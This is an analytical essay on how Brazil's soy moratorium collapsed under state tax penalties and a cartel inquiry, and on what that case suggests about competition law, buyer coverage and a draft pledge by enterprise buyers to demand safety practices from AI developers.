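The law makes an exception for companies that must apply stricter rules than Brazil's to comply with the law where they sell the product. A trader can therefore screen soy to meet the European Union's deforestation regulation and keep its tax benefits. This screening is much narrower than the moratorium's because the regulation has a later cut-off date and covers only goods sold in the EU, not soy bound for China.

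It's less clear whether the law covers a trader's own zero-deforestation commitment. The words "any other forms of commitments" are broad, and the parties that challenged the law read it as covering internal buying policies. But the law applies to companies that "participate" in a commitment, which suggests one made jointly with others. Most of the departing traders kept their individual commitments, so they presumably think the risk is small.

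Dino suspended the law on 26 December 2024, six days before it was due to take effect. He wrote that each company was free to choose its suppliers and that the state was using its tax system to retaliate against a legitimate business practice. He also noted that the state legislature's constitutional committee had found the bill unconstitutional.

Four months later, Dino partly changed his mind. On 28 April 2025 he restored the clause on tax benefits and public land, with effect from 1 January 2026, according to the vote of his colleague Fachin (2025). The delay gave the traders eight months to decide what to do. Dino reasoned that a state doesn't have to subsidise companies whose private rules go beyond the law.

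### The cartel case

The second attack came through CADE, Brazil's competition agency. CADE (2024) told the Senate that its inquiry followed a complaint from the lower house's agriculture committee. The inquiry concerned possible collusion between competitors that had agreed not to buy certain farm products.

On 18 August 2025 CADE's investigators announced a cartel investigation and ordered the companies to suspend the moratorium until it ended (CADE (2025)). The trade associations and several traders appealed to the agency's tribunal. CADE's *Ata da 255ª Sessão Ordinária de Julgamento* (2025), the minutes of the hearing, lists 30 companies with an interest in the case, including Cargill, Bunge, ADM and China's Cofco. The tribunal kept the order but postponed it to 1 January 2026, the day the tax clause was due to return.

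Abiove, a trade association for soy processors and exporters, then asked Dino to freeze the case. He did so on 5 November, without giving the growers' associations the 48 hours they had requested to respond. His order, *Tutela Provisória Incidental na Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade 7.774 Mato Grosso* (2025), also stopped a group lawsuit in Mato Grosso's capital, Cuiabá, and a related case in São Paulo. Dino wanted to avoid conflicting decisions in disputes worth billions of reais.

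| Date | Tax clause | Cartel case |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | Dino suspends it | |
| 28 April 2025 | Dino restores it from 1 January 2026 | |
| 18 August 2025 | | CADE's investigators order a halt to the pact |
| 30 September 2025 | | CADE's tribunal postpones the halt to 1 January 2026 |
| 5 November 2025 | | Dino freezes the case |
| 1 January 2026 | Takes effect | Still frozen |
| 12 August 2026 | Supreme Court upholds it | Supreme Court ends the case |

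CADE opened an investigation and issued an interim order, but it never reached a final judgment on whether the traders had broken competition law. Critics of the pact have since overstated what the agency decided. A speaker at a Senate hearing in May, recorded in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2026), said CADE had considered the pact a cartel.

### Why the traders left

The large traders withdrew in January 2026, after the main soy-growing states revoked tax benefits for participants, according to the Associated Press report in Mongabay's *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (2026). The sequence of court orders supports the view that the lost tax benefits led them to leave. On 1 January the cartel case was suspended but the tax clause was in force, so a trader that stayed in the pact would lose money immediately.

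*STF julga regra que tirou tradings com R$ 4,7 bilhões da Moratória* (Machado da Costa, 2026) links the traders' exit from the pact to 4.7 billion reais, a little under $1 billion. Even if the traders would have received that over several years, few of their customers were offering them a comparable amount to stay.

An invented example shows how the choice may have looked to one company. A trader buys 10 million tonnes of soy a year in a state, and its tax benefits are worth $4 a tonne, or $40 million. Customers who insist on the moratorium buy 2 million of those tonnes. If the trader stayed in the pact and lost its benefits, those customers would have to pay an extra $20 a tonne to make up for the loss, which is 5% if soy costs $400. The trader could instead leave the pact, keep its benefits and offer those customers soy from farms it has checked itself.

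Once one trader leaves, those that stay are worse off. In the same example, a trader that has left can offer farmers up to $4 a tonne more than one that has stayed, and it can also buy from the blocked farms. A trader that valued the moratorium might therefore have left because it expected the others to leave.

The cartel case probably added to the pressure. Dino's freeze was temporary, and he had written that companies could seek damages and penalties once the Supreme Court ruled. Leaving wouldn't protect a trader from claims about the past, but it would prevent new ones. In February 2026, *Sustainable soy* (Chandrasekhar) still described both the cartel investigation and the loss of tax benefits as threats to companies that worked together on deforestation-free soy.

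### The ruling of 12 August 2026

Early in 2026 the Supreme Court sent the dispute to its conciliation centre and gave the parties 90 days, which the judges could extend, to seek a settlement (Datagro). The court eventually had to decide the case itself.

Dino proposed an "idea of balance" in which private companies may buy soy from whomever they like and a state may decide which companies receive its incentives. Macia (2026), in *STF valida moratória da soja, mas mantém restrições*, reports that the majority agreed, holding that the moratorium didn't violate the constitution and keeping the restrictions on incentives in the state laws of Mato Grosso and Rondônia. The court added that such restrictions can start only in the following year or after 90 days, depending on the case.

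Six justices found the pact valid. One of them, the court's president, Edson Fachin, would have struck down the tax restrictions because he thought a state can't use taxes to penalise companies for protecting the environment more than the law requires. Dino had said much the same in December 2024. Three other justices, led by Dias Toffoli, thought the court should leave the question of the pact's validity to CADE.

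The majority instead ended the CADE case. According to Richter (2026), in *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja*, the court ordered the agency to shelve the proceedings that contested the moratorium or sought compensation. This protects the traders, but no competition authority finished examining the evidence on prices, market shares or excluded farms, so buyers in other countries can't learn much from the ruling about how such an authority would judge a similar pact.

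The growers' side hasn't entirely given up. In September Bressane told AgriBrasilis that the decision was binding, but that the parties could still appeal to the Supreme Court itself. He also argued that a valid pact doesn't give its members immunity for everything they do under it. That seems right, because a court could uphold a rule against buying soy from cleared land and still punish traders who used their meetings to agree on prices.

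Abiove welcomed the end of years of legal uncertainty but thought the ruling was unlikely to revive the pact. The ruling removed the main threat of punishment under competition law, but the financial penalty for taking part remained, so Abiove's doubt is further evidence that the tax benefits mattered most. Researchers expect the pact's end to lead to the loss of 1.4 million hectares of forest over ten years.

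### When competing buyers may refuse a supplier together

A company acting alone can usually refuse to buy from any supplier. The legal risk starts when competitors agree to refuse the same one, because a supplier that loses nearly all its customers has few others to turn to and may have to accept whatever terms they set. Competition authorities also worry that companies that meet to discuss suppliers will end up discussing prices. The same concerns would apply to AI buyers that compete with each other.

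In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which means deciding whether the agreement harms competition overall.

Some group boycotts belong to the first category. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), a small appliance shop in San Francisco accused a larger competitor of getting manufacturers and distributors to agree not to supply it on normal terms. The US Supreme Court held that such an agreement was illegal even if the loss of one small shop made little difference to shoppers. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the court said it had generally limited automatic condemnation to cases where companies with market power boycott suppliers or customers to stop them from dealing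 with a competitor.

Signatories to a deforestation pledge, by contrast, want farmers to stop clearing forest, whoever else the farmers sell to. Farmers also don't compete with traders, so a US court would probably apply the rule of reason. The legal risk would be much greater if signatories also told farmers not to sell to traders outside the pact.

Under the rule of reason, signatories can't defend a pact by its social benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), clothing makers had jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, and the court held that the boycott was illegal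 even if the copying was too. Soy traders in an American court couldn't have defended their pact by pointing to the forest it had saved. They would have needed to show that it did little harm to competition, or that it helped competition by, for example, giving customers an environmental claim they could trust.

EU law is more accommodating. In 2023 the European Commission issued new guidelines on cooperation between competitors, with a chapter on sustainability agreements. Under these guidelines, a shared sustainability standard is unlikely to restrict competition if it meets six conditions:

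- The process for writing it is transparent, and any interested competitor can take part.
- Companies that don't want to join have no obligation to comply.
- Participants remain free to go further than the standard.
- They share no commercially sensitive information beyond what the standard needs.
- Companies that stayed out at first can adopt it later on fair terms.
- Either it causes no significant rise in price or loss of quality, or the participants hold no more than 20% of any affected market.

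The 20% limit is a problem for a pledge that needs wide coverage to work. At 20% coverage, non-compliant suppliers lose no sales unless they make up more than 80% of supply. A pledge big enough to make suppliers lose many sales would normally have to pass the other test, by showing that it doesn't raise prices or reduce quality much. An agreement that fails both tests can still qualify for an exemption if its benefits outweigh the harm and reach consumers in the affected market. It is hard to calculate how much of the benefit from a standing forest goes to European shoppers.

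The guidelines are less strict about sharing information. Competitors can generally set up a database of suppliers with good or bad environmental practices, provided that each company still decides for itself where to buy. The soy traders went further by agreeing to refuse every farm on their list.

| Form of pledge | Example | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company writes and enforces its own policy | Unilever's palm oil policy | Low |
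| An outside body sets an open standard, and each company chooses its own suppliers | RE100 | Low |
| A public list of suppliers that companies may consult | The list of farms that Brazil's environment ministry can publish | Low if companies decide separately |
| Competitors agree to refuse everyone on a shared list | The soy moratorium | Higher, and rises with coverage |
| Competitors also agree on the price or premium they will pay | None of the four cases | Very high |

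Each company has to actually make its own decision. If ten companies agree on their policies in private and then publish them separately in the same week, a court can treat the policies as one agreement. Unilever's offer to Wilmar in 2013 was safer because one customer made its own contract conditional on one supplier's conduct. Kuok wanted other palm oil companies to commit at the same time, which would have needed more care.

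Signatories can reduce the risk by having an independent organisation collect the data and publish only what buyers need to apply the standard. Each company should keep its prices, volumes and purchasing plans to itself. A lawyer should also attend the meetings and keep minutes, since the companies may have to prove years later that they never talked about prices.

The drawback of these precautions is that separate systems leave more gaps than a shared list. A group of buyers with a small share of the market might reasonably accept a shared list. Buyers with most of the market should probably start with an open standard and consult a competition authority before going further.

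### Warning signs and defences

The traders depended on Mato Grosso's government for tax benefits, and the moratorium's opponents needed that same government to act for them, which was probably the clearest warning sign. The state's politicians had good reason to listen to growers, and the state could punish the traders without proving that they had done anything wrong. A signatory should therefore know which of its tax benefits, licences and public contracts come from governments that answer to the suppliers it plans to refuse to buy from.

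Another sign was that the pledge was much stricter than the law. Farmers who had cleared forest with permits made good witnesses against the pact, unlike those who had cleared it illegally. The traders could have eased this grievance by adopting the proposed reform, which was more lenient towards legal clearing. They could also have given growers seats on the working group, though that might have slowed decisions and weakened the rules.

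Before they launch a pledge, signatories should get a legal opinion that covers tax and public contracts as well as competition law. They should update it whenever a bill threatens the pledge, because no lawyer in 2006 could have predicted a state law passed 18 years later. In the United States, companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed agreement. The European Commission offers informal guidance on new kinds of agreement. Neither the letter nor the guidance would stop a legislature from changing the tax rules.

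Government endorsement helps, but it has to come from the government with power over the matter at issue. Brazil's environment ministry and its environmental enforcement agency, Ibama, sent lawyers to speak at CADE's hearing in September 2025. Their support may have made it harder to portray the pact as an ordinary cartel, but it couldn't protect the traders' benefits in Mato Grosso, because the state government controlled those.

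A public list of suppliers, run by a government or an independent body, can outlast the coalition that first used it. When the traders left the moratorium, they also left the system that had kept their decisions consistent. If the list stays public, one company can keep using it alone, and so can a bank or a foreign importer that never joined the coalition. The growers might still object to the list, but they would find it harder to accuse a company that consults it of belonging to a cartel.

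The best commercial defence is a customer at home who will still pay for the pledge after it becomes expensive. In the example of the trader with $40 million at stake, the customers who insisted on the moratorium bought only a fifth of the soy. If they had bought four fifths, a premium of $5 a tonne would have covered the loss. They would also need to insist on the shared pact, since a trader that can satisfy them with its own checks has no reason to give up its tax benefits. An import law has a further advantage in Mato Grosso, because of the exemption for rules that apply where the product is sold. If China required its importers to refuse soy from newly cleared land, traders could enforce that rule on soy sold there without losing their benefits.

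## Who could sign an AI safety pledge, and how much of the market they hold

Enterprise AI buyers are the companies and public bodies that pay for access to AI models for their own work or products. Some already cooperate on purchasing, but mostly to get lower prices or information from vendors. A pledge not to buy from developers with poor safety practices would be a much bigger commitment. The groups most likely to sign one also hold a smaller share of the AI market than the soy traders held of theirs.

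### What AI buyers already ask for together

The GovAI Coalition, a group of US public agencies, began after vendors hesitated to tell city staff in San José, California, how their AI products handled privacy and data, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. Staff in other agencies had the same complaint, so San José called a meeting in November 2023, which about 50 agencies attended. In March 2024 the coalition published templates that any agency could use, including the AI FactSheet, a form on which a vendor describes its product, and a standard vendor agreement (City of San José's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024)). A small town has little hope of getting special terms from a large software company, but it can send the same form that other agencies use.

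Hospitals, banks and governments have similar arrangements.

| Effort | Who takes part | What it asks of vendors |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI Coalition | US public agencies, about 50 at the first meeting | A completed FactSheet and standard contract terms |
| Coalition for Health AI | Hospitals, health companies and AI developers | A "model card" on a tool's intended use, data and known risks |
| FS-ISAC, a security group for financial companies | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Answers to a vendor risk assessment published in 2024 |
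| US executive order of July 2025 | Federal agencies | Language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral |
| EU model contract clauses | Public bodies that choose to use them | Terms on risk management, data and human oversight |
| UK procurement guidance of 2024 | Government departments | Disclosure of how bidders use AI |

Only the US order makes a purchase depend on how the language model itself behaves, specifically on its accuracy and political neutrality. None of these requirements makes a purchase depend on how a developer tests or secures its most capable models. Companies seldom publish their AI contracts, so some buyers may have negotiated such terms privately, but other buyers can't join a private agreement. It is also hard to name a developer that changed how it trains or tests a model because of one of these forms.

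The US government pools its purchasing power to get better prices. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) announced a 27-month agreement that gives federal agencies a 50% discount on OpenAI's ChatGPT starting in October. Since the GSA can negotiate one price for the whole government, it could presumably negotiate safety terms too.

But agencies don't always start with a list of requirements. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) that some agencies awarded new contracts to get AI, while in other cases the industry introduced it to them. An agency that gets an AI model as an addition to software it already uses may never have a good opportunity to set conditions.

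### Who pays the leading developers

Anthropic's share offering has made its customers easier to study than those of its competitors. OpenAI's figures come mostly from its executives' public remarks.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | About $10 billion |
| Share from businesses | About 80% | Just over 50% |
| Share sold through cloud companies | 48% | Not known |

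Anthropic's quarterly revenue comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and both OpenAI figures come from *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026). The 80% is for the first half of the year, when customers who pay by usage brought in about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in revenue, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Kahn calls these enterprise customers, but they only roughly match "business" customers, because an individual programmer can pay by usage and a company can buy subscriptions.

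Businesses provided about 40% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026 and more than half by August, according to 凤凰网's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. A pledge by business buyers would therefore have more influence over OpenAI than it would have had a year earlier, but it wouldn't affect the consumers who provide nearly half of the company's revenue.

Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in 2026, though none provided more than 10% (McEachran (2026), *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*). At the third quarter's revenue rate, that share would be about $4.2 billion a quarter. Anthropic had 11,900 business customers that each brought in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025 (Tully (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). A campaigner would find it far easier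 to persuade the five largest customers than even a tenth of those 11,900.

### Coverage for three possible coalitions

Any estimate of coverage is rough, because developers don't publish their sales by industry. The estimates below treat OpenAI and Anthropic as the whole market, worth $26.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If businesses provided 80% of Anthropic's revenue and 50% of OpenAI's, they spent about $18.4 billion, or 69% of the total.

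- **Large banks.** Finance and insurance produce about 7% of US output, and banks buy a lot of software. The estimate assumes that large banks account for 10% of business spending on the two developers, with a plausible range of 5–15%.
- **The Fortune 500.** These are the largest US companies by revenue. The estimate assumes they account for 40% of business spending, with a range of 25–60%. It leaves out what Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft resell. The share could be low because young software companies and foreign firms also buy a lot of AI.
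- **Cloud companies.** Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power and resell other companies' models. The estimate assumes that they handle 48% of Anthropic's sales and 10% of OpenAI's, with a range of 0–20% for OpenAI.

| Coalition | Quarterly purchases | Coverage | Range | Non-compliant share of supply needed before any goes unsold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large banks | $1.8 billion | 7% | 3–10% | 93% |
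| Fortune 500 | $7.4 billion | 28% | 17–41% | 72% |
| Cloud companies | $9.1 billion | 34% | 30–38% | 66% |
| Fortune 500 and cloud companies | $12.8 billion | 48% | | 52% |

The last row is less than the sum of the two above it because some Fortune 500 companies buy through the cloud. We assume they do so as often as other businesses.

None of these coalitions is close to the soy traders' 90%. If OpenAI failed the pledge's condition and Anthropic met it, 37% of supply would be non-compliant, and customers outside even the largest coalition could buy all of it. If instead Anthropic failed and OpenAI met it, 63% would be non-compliant. Customers outside the largest coalition could buy only 52% of supply, so Anthropic would lose about a sixth of its sales. Including models from Google, Meta and Chinese developers in the market would probably lower every coalition's coverage, since many of their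 users are consumers or live outside the United States.

The arithmetic may understate the buyers' influence, however, because an AI developer can often take on a new customer without turning anyone away. When a bank moves to such a developer, its old developer loses a customer and has nobody to replace it, however small the coalition. In the soy market, by contrast, when signatories buy up the compliant soy, other buyers have to take what is left. Something similar could happen in AI if computing power is so scarce that the bank's new developer has to limit its customers' use and some of them go to the old one.

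Developers also have costs they can't easily cut. Tully reports that Anthropic's contracts for computing capacity total $630 billion and that 70% of this is non-cancellable. Its customers can usually reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.56 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). If large banks provided 10% of its business revenue, or about 8% of the total, losing them while its costs stayed the same would have eliminated almost all of that profit.

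But a fast-growing developer could soon make up the loss. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% between the second and third quarters, and at that pace the company would replace the banks' spending in about three weeks. Anthropic also held more than $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. A pledge by banks would therefore be a nuisance to Anthropic, and a serious threat only if its growth slowed or many other customers joined.

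Customers' freedom to leave may not last either. Anthropic has been offering business customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. By June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of such business still to deliver, slightly less than one quarter's revenue, so most customers were still free to leave. Companies interested in a pledge have a reason to organise before they sign long contracts.

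### Whether cloud companies could play the soy traders' part

Cloud companies now stand between AI developers and many of their customers, much as the soy traders stood between farms and food brands. Anthropic made 11% of its sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds in 2023 and 47%, or about $2.16 billion, in 2025, according to 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, which relays a Reuters report. If Amazon and Google both refused to offer a developer's models, many companies would need a new supplier, contract and security review to keep using them.

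Soy traders such as Cargill, however, bought the beans and resold them. Anthropic sets the price of its models and provides the service itself, and the cloud company keeps a commission of about 16 cents on the dollar, so the cloud company is closer to a shop selling goods on consignment. Few Amazon soy farmers could ship their own beans to Europe, but Anthropic makes about half its sales without a cloud company, so a customer that can't find Claude in one company's catalogue can go to Anthropic directly.

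The greater difference is that Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic. Amazon valued its stake at $74.2 billion, according to Fortune (2026), but investors later valued Anthropic at more than twice the estimate behind that figure. If the commission rate stayed at 16%, cloud companies earned about $1.25 billion from reselling Claude in the first half of 2026. A 2% fall in the value of Amazon's stake would cost it more than all of those commissions. Amazon therefore has a much stronger financial interest in Anthropic's success than in commissions, and refusing to sell Claude would damage both its stake and its commission income.

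Anthropic's strategic business partners mainly hold a class of shares that normally carries no votes, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so ownership gives them little formal control. Amazon could still threaten to stop reselling Claude or to withhold future investment, but it can't use its shares to elect directors who would adopt a stricter safety policy.

They also compete with Anthropic and supply its computing power. Anthropic has promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI for cloud capacity, so if its sales collapsed, some of its largest suppliers would suffer too. Google sells its own Gemini models alongside Claude. A safety rule written by Google could exclude a competitor's model for reasons that have little to do with safety, and a competition authority would have good reason to suspect it. The soy traders competed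 with one another, but they didn't own some of the farms on their list while competing with the others.

Cloud companies are therefore unlikely to start a pledge that might exclude Anthropic. They would be more useful helping their customers keep one. A cloud company already controls which models appear in its catalogue and can let each customer block some of them. It could attach an independent body's assessment to every model and let signatories hide those that fail, without refusing any model itself. Cargill changed its mind only after McDonald's and British supermarkets made demands, and Amazon and Google would probably need similar requests from their largest business customers to act.

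### Why a company might refuse to sign

A company that refuses to use the best model may fall behind competitors that keep using it. Suppose a company pays $10 million a year for the best model, which does work worth $40 million to it, and the next-best model costs the same but does work worth only $36 million. Signing the pledge would cost the company $4 million a year if the best model fails the pledge's condition, but almost nothing if it meets the condition, however large the gap between the two models.

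Events in 2026 suggest that businesses care a great deal about this gap. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to models that users liked less, at a time when OpenAI had an impressive new one. OpenAI's revenue from businesses rose by 32% in July alone. Signatories may therefore not accept a worse model for long. But the growth also shows that companies can change developers within months, which Facebook couldn't do with its power company. A leading model may not stay ahead for long, so the disadvantage of refusing it may be temporary.

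Companies also have a commercial reason to keep a second supplier ready. McEachran reports that Anthropic's prospectus prompted questions about depending too heavily on one AI vendor. A company that can already run its work on two developers' models can join a pledge more easily, and its threat to leave either developer is more credible.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, often for little more than the cost of the hardware, are harder to address with a pledge. If a pledge makes developers spend more on safety and raise their prices, some buyers outside it may switch to a free model that nobody monitors. This would be leakage, much like a farmer clearing forest in a municipality where signatories buy little soy. A signatory could also switch to such a model unless the pledge covered models it runs on its own machines.

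Refusing to buy also has less effect on a developer that gives its model away. It may earn its money from advertising or cloud services, and a boycott can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The pledge could still influence the next model if the developer also wants to sell a paid version to businesses. Open-weight models also give signatories a possible alternative when a commercial developer fails the condition.

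The last obstacle is that a buyer often suffers little of the harm that a safety pledge would prevent. A bank has good reason to ask whether a model could leak its customers' data, since it would have to pay for the damage, but less reason to ask whether criminals could use the same model to attack a hospital. This may help explain why existing vendor forms mainly cover privacy, data and how well a product works.

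In the example above, suppose the company's signature would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year, of which the company would suffer 2%, or $1 million. After costs, signing would benefit society by $46 million but lose the company $3 million. The forest pledges had the same problem, since clearing land in Borneo didn't affect how a KitKat tasted. Greenpeace solved it by making deforestation expensive for the brand. An AI campaign would need to do something similar, or begin with companies that suffer more of the harm themselves. Banks are attractive targets for cyberattacks and insurers pay for some of the damage, so finance may be a better place to start than its 7% coverage suggests.

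### The Defense Department's demand for fewer limits

One very large buyer, the US Department of Defense, has already tried to get a developer to drop some of its safety rules. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth told the department, which he heads, to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

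Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from a later court opinion. On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a "significant supply chain risk". On 6 March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

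Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two laws, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026), but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had ample support for its view that continuing to build Claude into its systems created a national security risk that the law covers.

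On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the head of the department "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The full court will probably agree, according to Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (20 November 2026). In the meantime, the ruling leaves the department's restriction in place.

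The department lost little by excluding Anthropic, because it had other suppliers. It reached an agreement with eight AI vendors to use their products in classified systems, according to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*. These vendors presumably accepted the "any lawful use" term, because Hegseth had ordered the term for AI contracts generally.

The exclusion also did little visible damage to Anthropic's sales. The $200 million contract was worth about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and in the quarter after the designation the company's revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion. Anthropic might have resisted a larger customer too, since giving way would have hurt its reputation for caution. But the case is consistent with the coverage estimates. A famous buyer with a small share of sales couldn't force a fast-growing developer to change its rules,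 and a safety coalition with a similar share should expect similar difficulty.

The restriction also applies to defence contractors when they use Claude in their work for the department. If a safety pledge required developers to keep limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons, an aerospace company that signed it could be committed to using developers the department wouldn't accept. Like the soy traders in Mato Grosso, the company would depend on a government that wanted the opposite of what the company had promised. It could keep separate AI tools for its defence work and exempt them from the pledge, but that would remove some of the uses the limits were meant to cover. Retailers, hospitals and banks with few defence contracts would risk much less by signing.

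## A draft safety pledge for AI buyers

A safety pledge for AI buyers would have to require something that developers don't already do and that outsiders can check. Finding something new to require has become harder. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and the EU has a code of practice on the same subjects.

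### What the law already requires

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies in full to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with very large amounts of computing power. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires them to publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Only the state's attorney general can sue over a violation, for at most $1 million.

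The EU code gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. These companies must write a safety framework before releasing a model (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*) and send a report to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. Illinois also requires yearly independent audits (ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026)).

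The US federal government relies on early access to AI models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let officials examine top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare reports that an earlier draft allowed 90. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only and says the administration reportedly finished it in August but didn't publish it. Buyers therefore can't tell what the government tests or what it finds.

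A pledge that repeated these rules wouldn't affect a developer that already obeyed them. It could still influence one that didn't, because the legal penalties are small. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $1 million in revenue about every 13 minutes.

### Six clauses

The draft below borrows its structure from RE100, in which an outside body applies one standard and each company chooses its own suppliers.

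1. The developer publishes a safety framework that covers training, internal use and release, and follows it.
2. Independent evaluators test each new model before the developer releases it or uses it extensively, and publish their main findings.
3. The developer reports serious incidents to the checking body within five days, including those that happen during testing or injure nobody. The body informs signatories.
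4. The developer gives 90 days' notice before weakening a safety commitment, and lets signatories end their contracts without penalty if it does.
5. These terms cover every model the developer trains, whoever uses it.
6. An independent body keeps a public list of developers that comply. Each signatory decides separately how to respond when a developer leaves the list.

| Clause | Evidence of a breach | Who could check today | What signatories would do |
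|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | A promised assessment is missing | Anyone who reads the documents | Publish the breach, then stop new contracts if it continues |
| Outside tests | A model comes out without published findings | Anyone, though few can judge the tests | Stop new contracts for that model |
| Incident reports | A victim, employee or regulator reveals an unreported incident | Victims, journalists and the attorney general | Move a share of spending |
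| Notice | An older version of the framework is stricter | Anyone with a saved copy | End contracts or move a share of spending |
| Every model | Records show training or internal use that the developer didn't declare | Almost nobody outside government | Publish what is missing |
| One list | The developer withholds data | No such body exists yet | Treat the developer as unlisted |

The soy traders could refuse a farm's beans immediately because another farm's beans were just as good. A company that has built its software around one model needs longer to switch, so the draft never requires signatories to stop using a model immediately. Stopping new contracts is easy for the buyer but hurts the developer slowly. Moving a share of spending to another developer hurts sooner but requires the buyer to have a second supplier. The pledge shouldn't specify the share, because competition authorities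 would scrutinize competitors more closely if they had agreed on one.

The pledge needs a start date. The soy pact's original cut-off was the day the traders announced it, which gave farmers no time to clear land first. An AI pledge could take effect a few months after its announcement and exempt models released before the start date. Developers might bring some releases forward, but few of the exempt models would stay in use for long.

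### Frameworks and changes to them

A dispute over OpenAI shows how the framework clause might work. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. OpenAI's framework promised to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the documents for OpenAI's next major models contained no tiers. OpenAI said it was confident it complied. It had published evaluations under a different internal framework, but the Midas Project says these don't assess loss of control.

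The Midas Project needed only public documents to make this case. If a court agreed with it on all three counts, the penalty would be at most $3 million. If large banks account for 10% of business spending, as assumed earlier, they pay OpenAI about $500 million a quarter, and moving 1% of that elsewhere would cost the company $5 million in sales. The clause could therefore have some additional effect even though it largely repeats SB 53.

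Each developer writes its own promises. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune. If signatories punish only broken promises, OpenAI would have been better off not mentioning tiers. The AI pledge therefore needs minimum standards, like those Chandra used to judge palm oil policies. A framework should at least name the capabilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, state what those safeguards are, and identify who can stop a release.

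Developers can also withdraw promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and in November critics cited that decision in a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so customers may hear about a change only after it has happened.

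Ninety days' notice would have given Anthropic's customers time to object, and the right to leave would have given Anthropic some reason to listen, especially to those with multi-year contracts and a minimum spend. Anthropic could still have broken its commitments. Soy traders and RE100 members could also weaken or abandon their promises, and neither pledge had an effective way to stop them.

A developer may call any change an improvement, so the pledge should define a weaker commitment as one that permits something the old version forbade. Replacing a promise to pause with several smaller safeguards would then require notice, even if the developer believed the new package was safer. This requirement seems reasonable because the developer could still make the change.

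### Outside tests and incident reports

SB 53 requires developers to disclose how much outside evaluators contributed to their risk assessments, but a developer that used none can say so and still comply. The EU code requires independent external evaluators, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. For developers that follow the code, the pledge would mainly add published findings and earlier testing.

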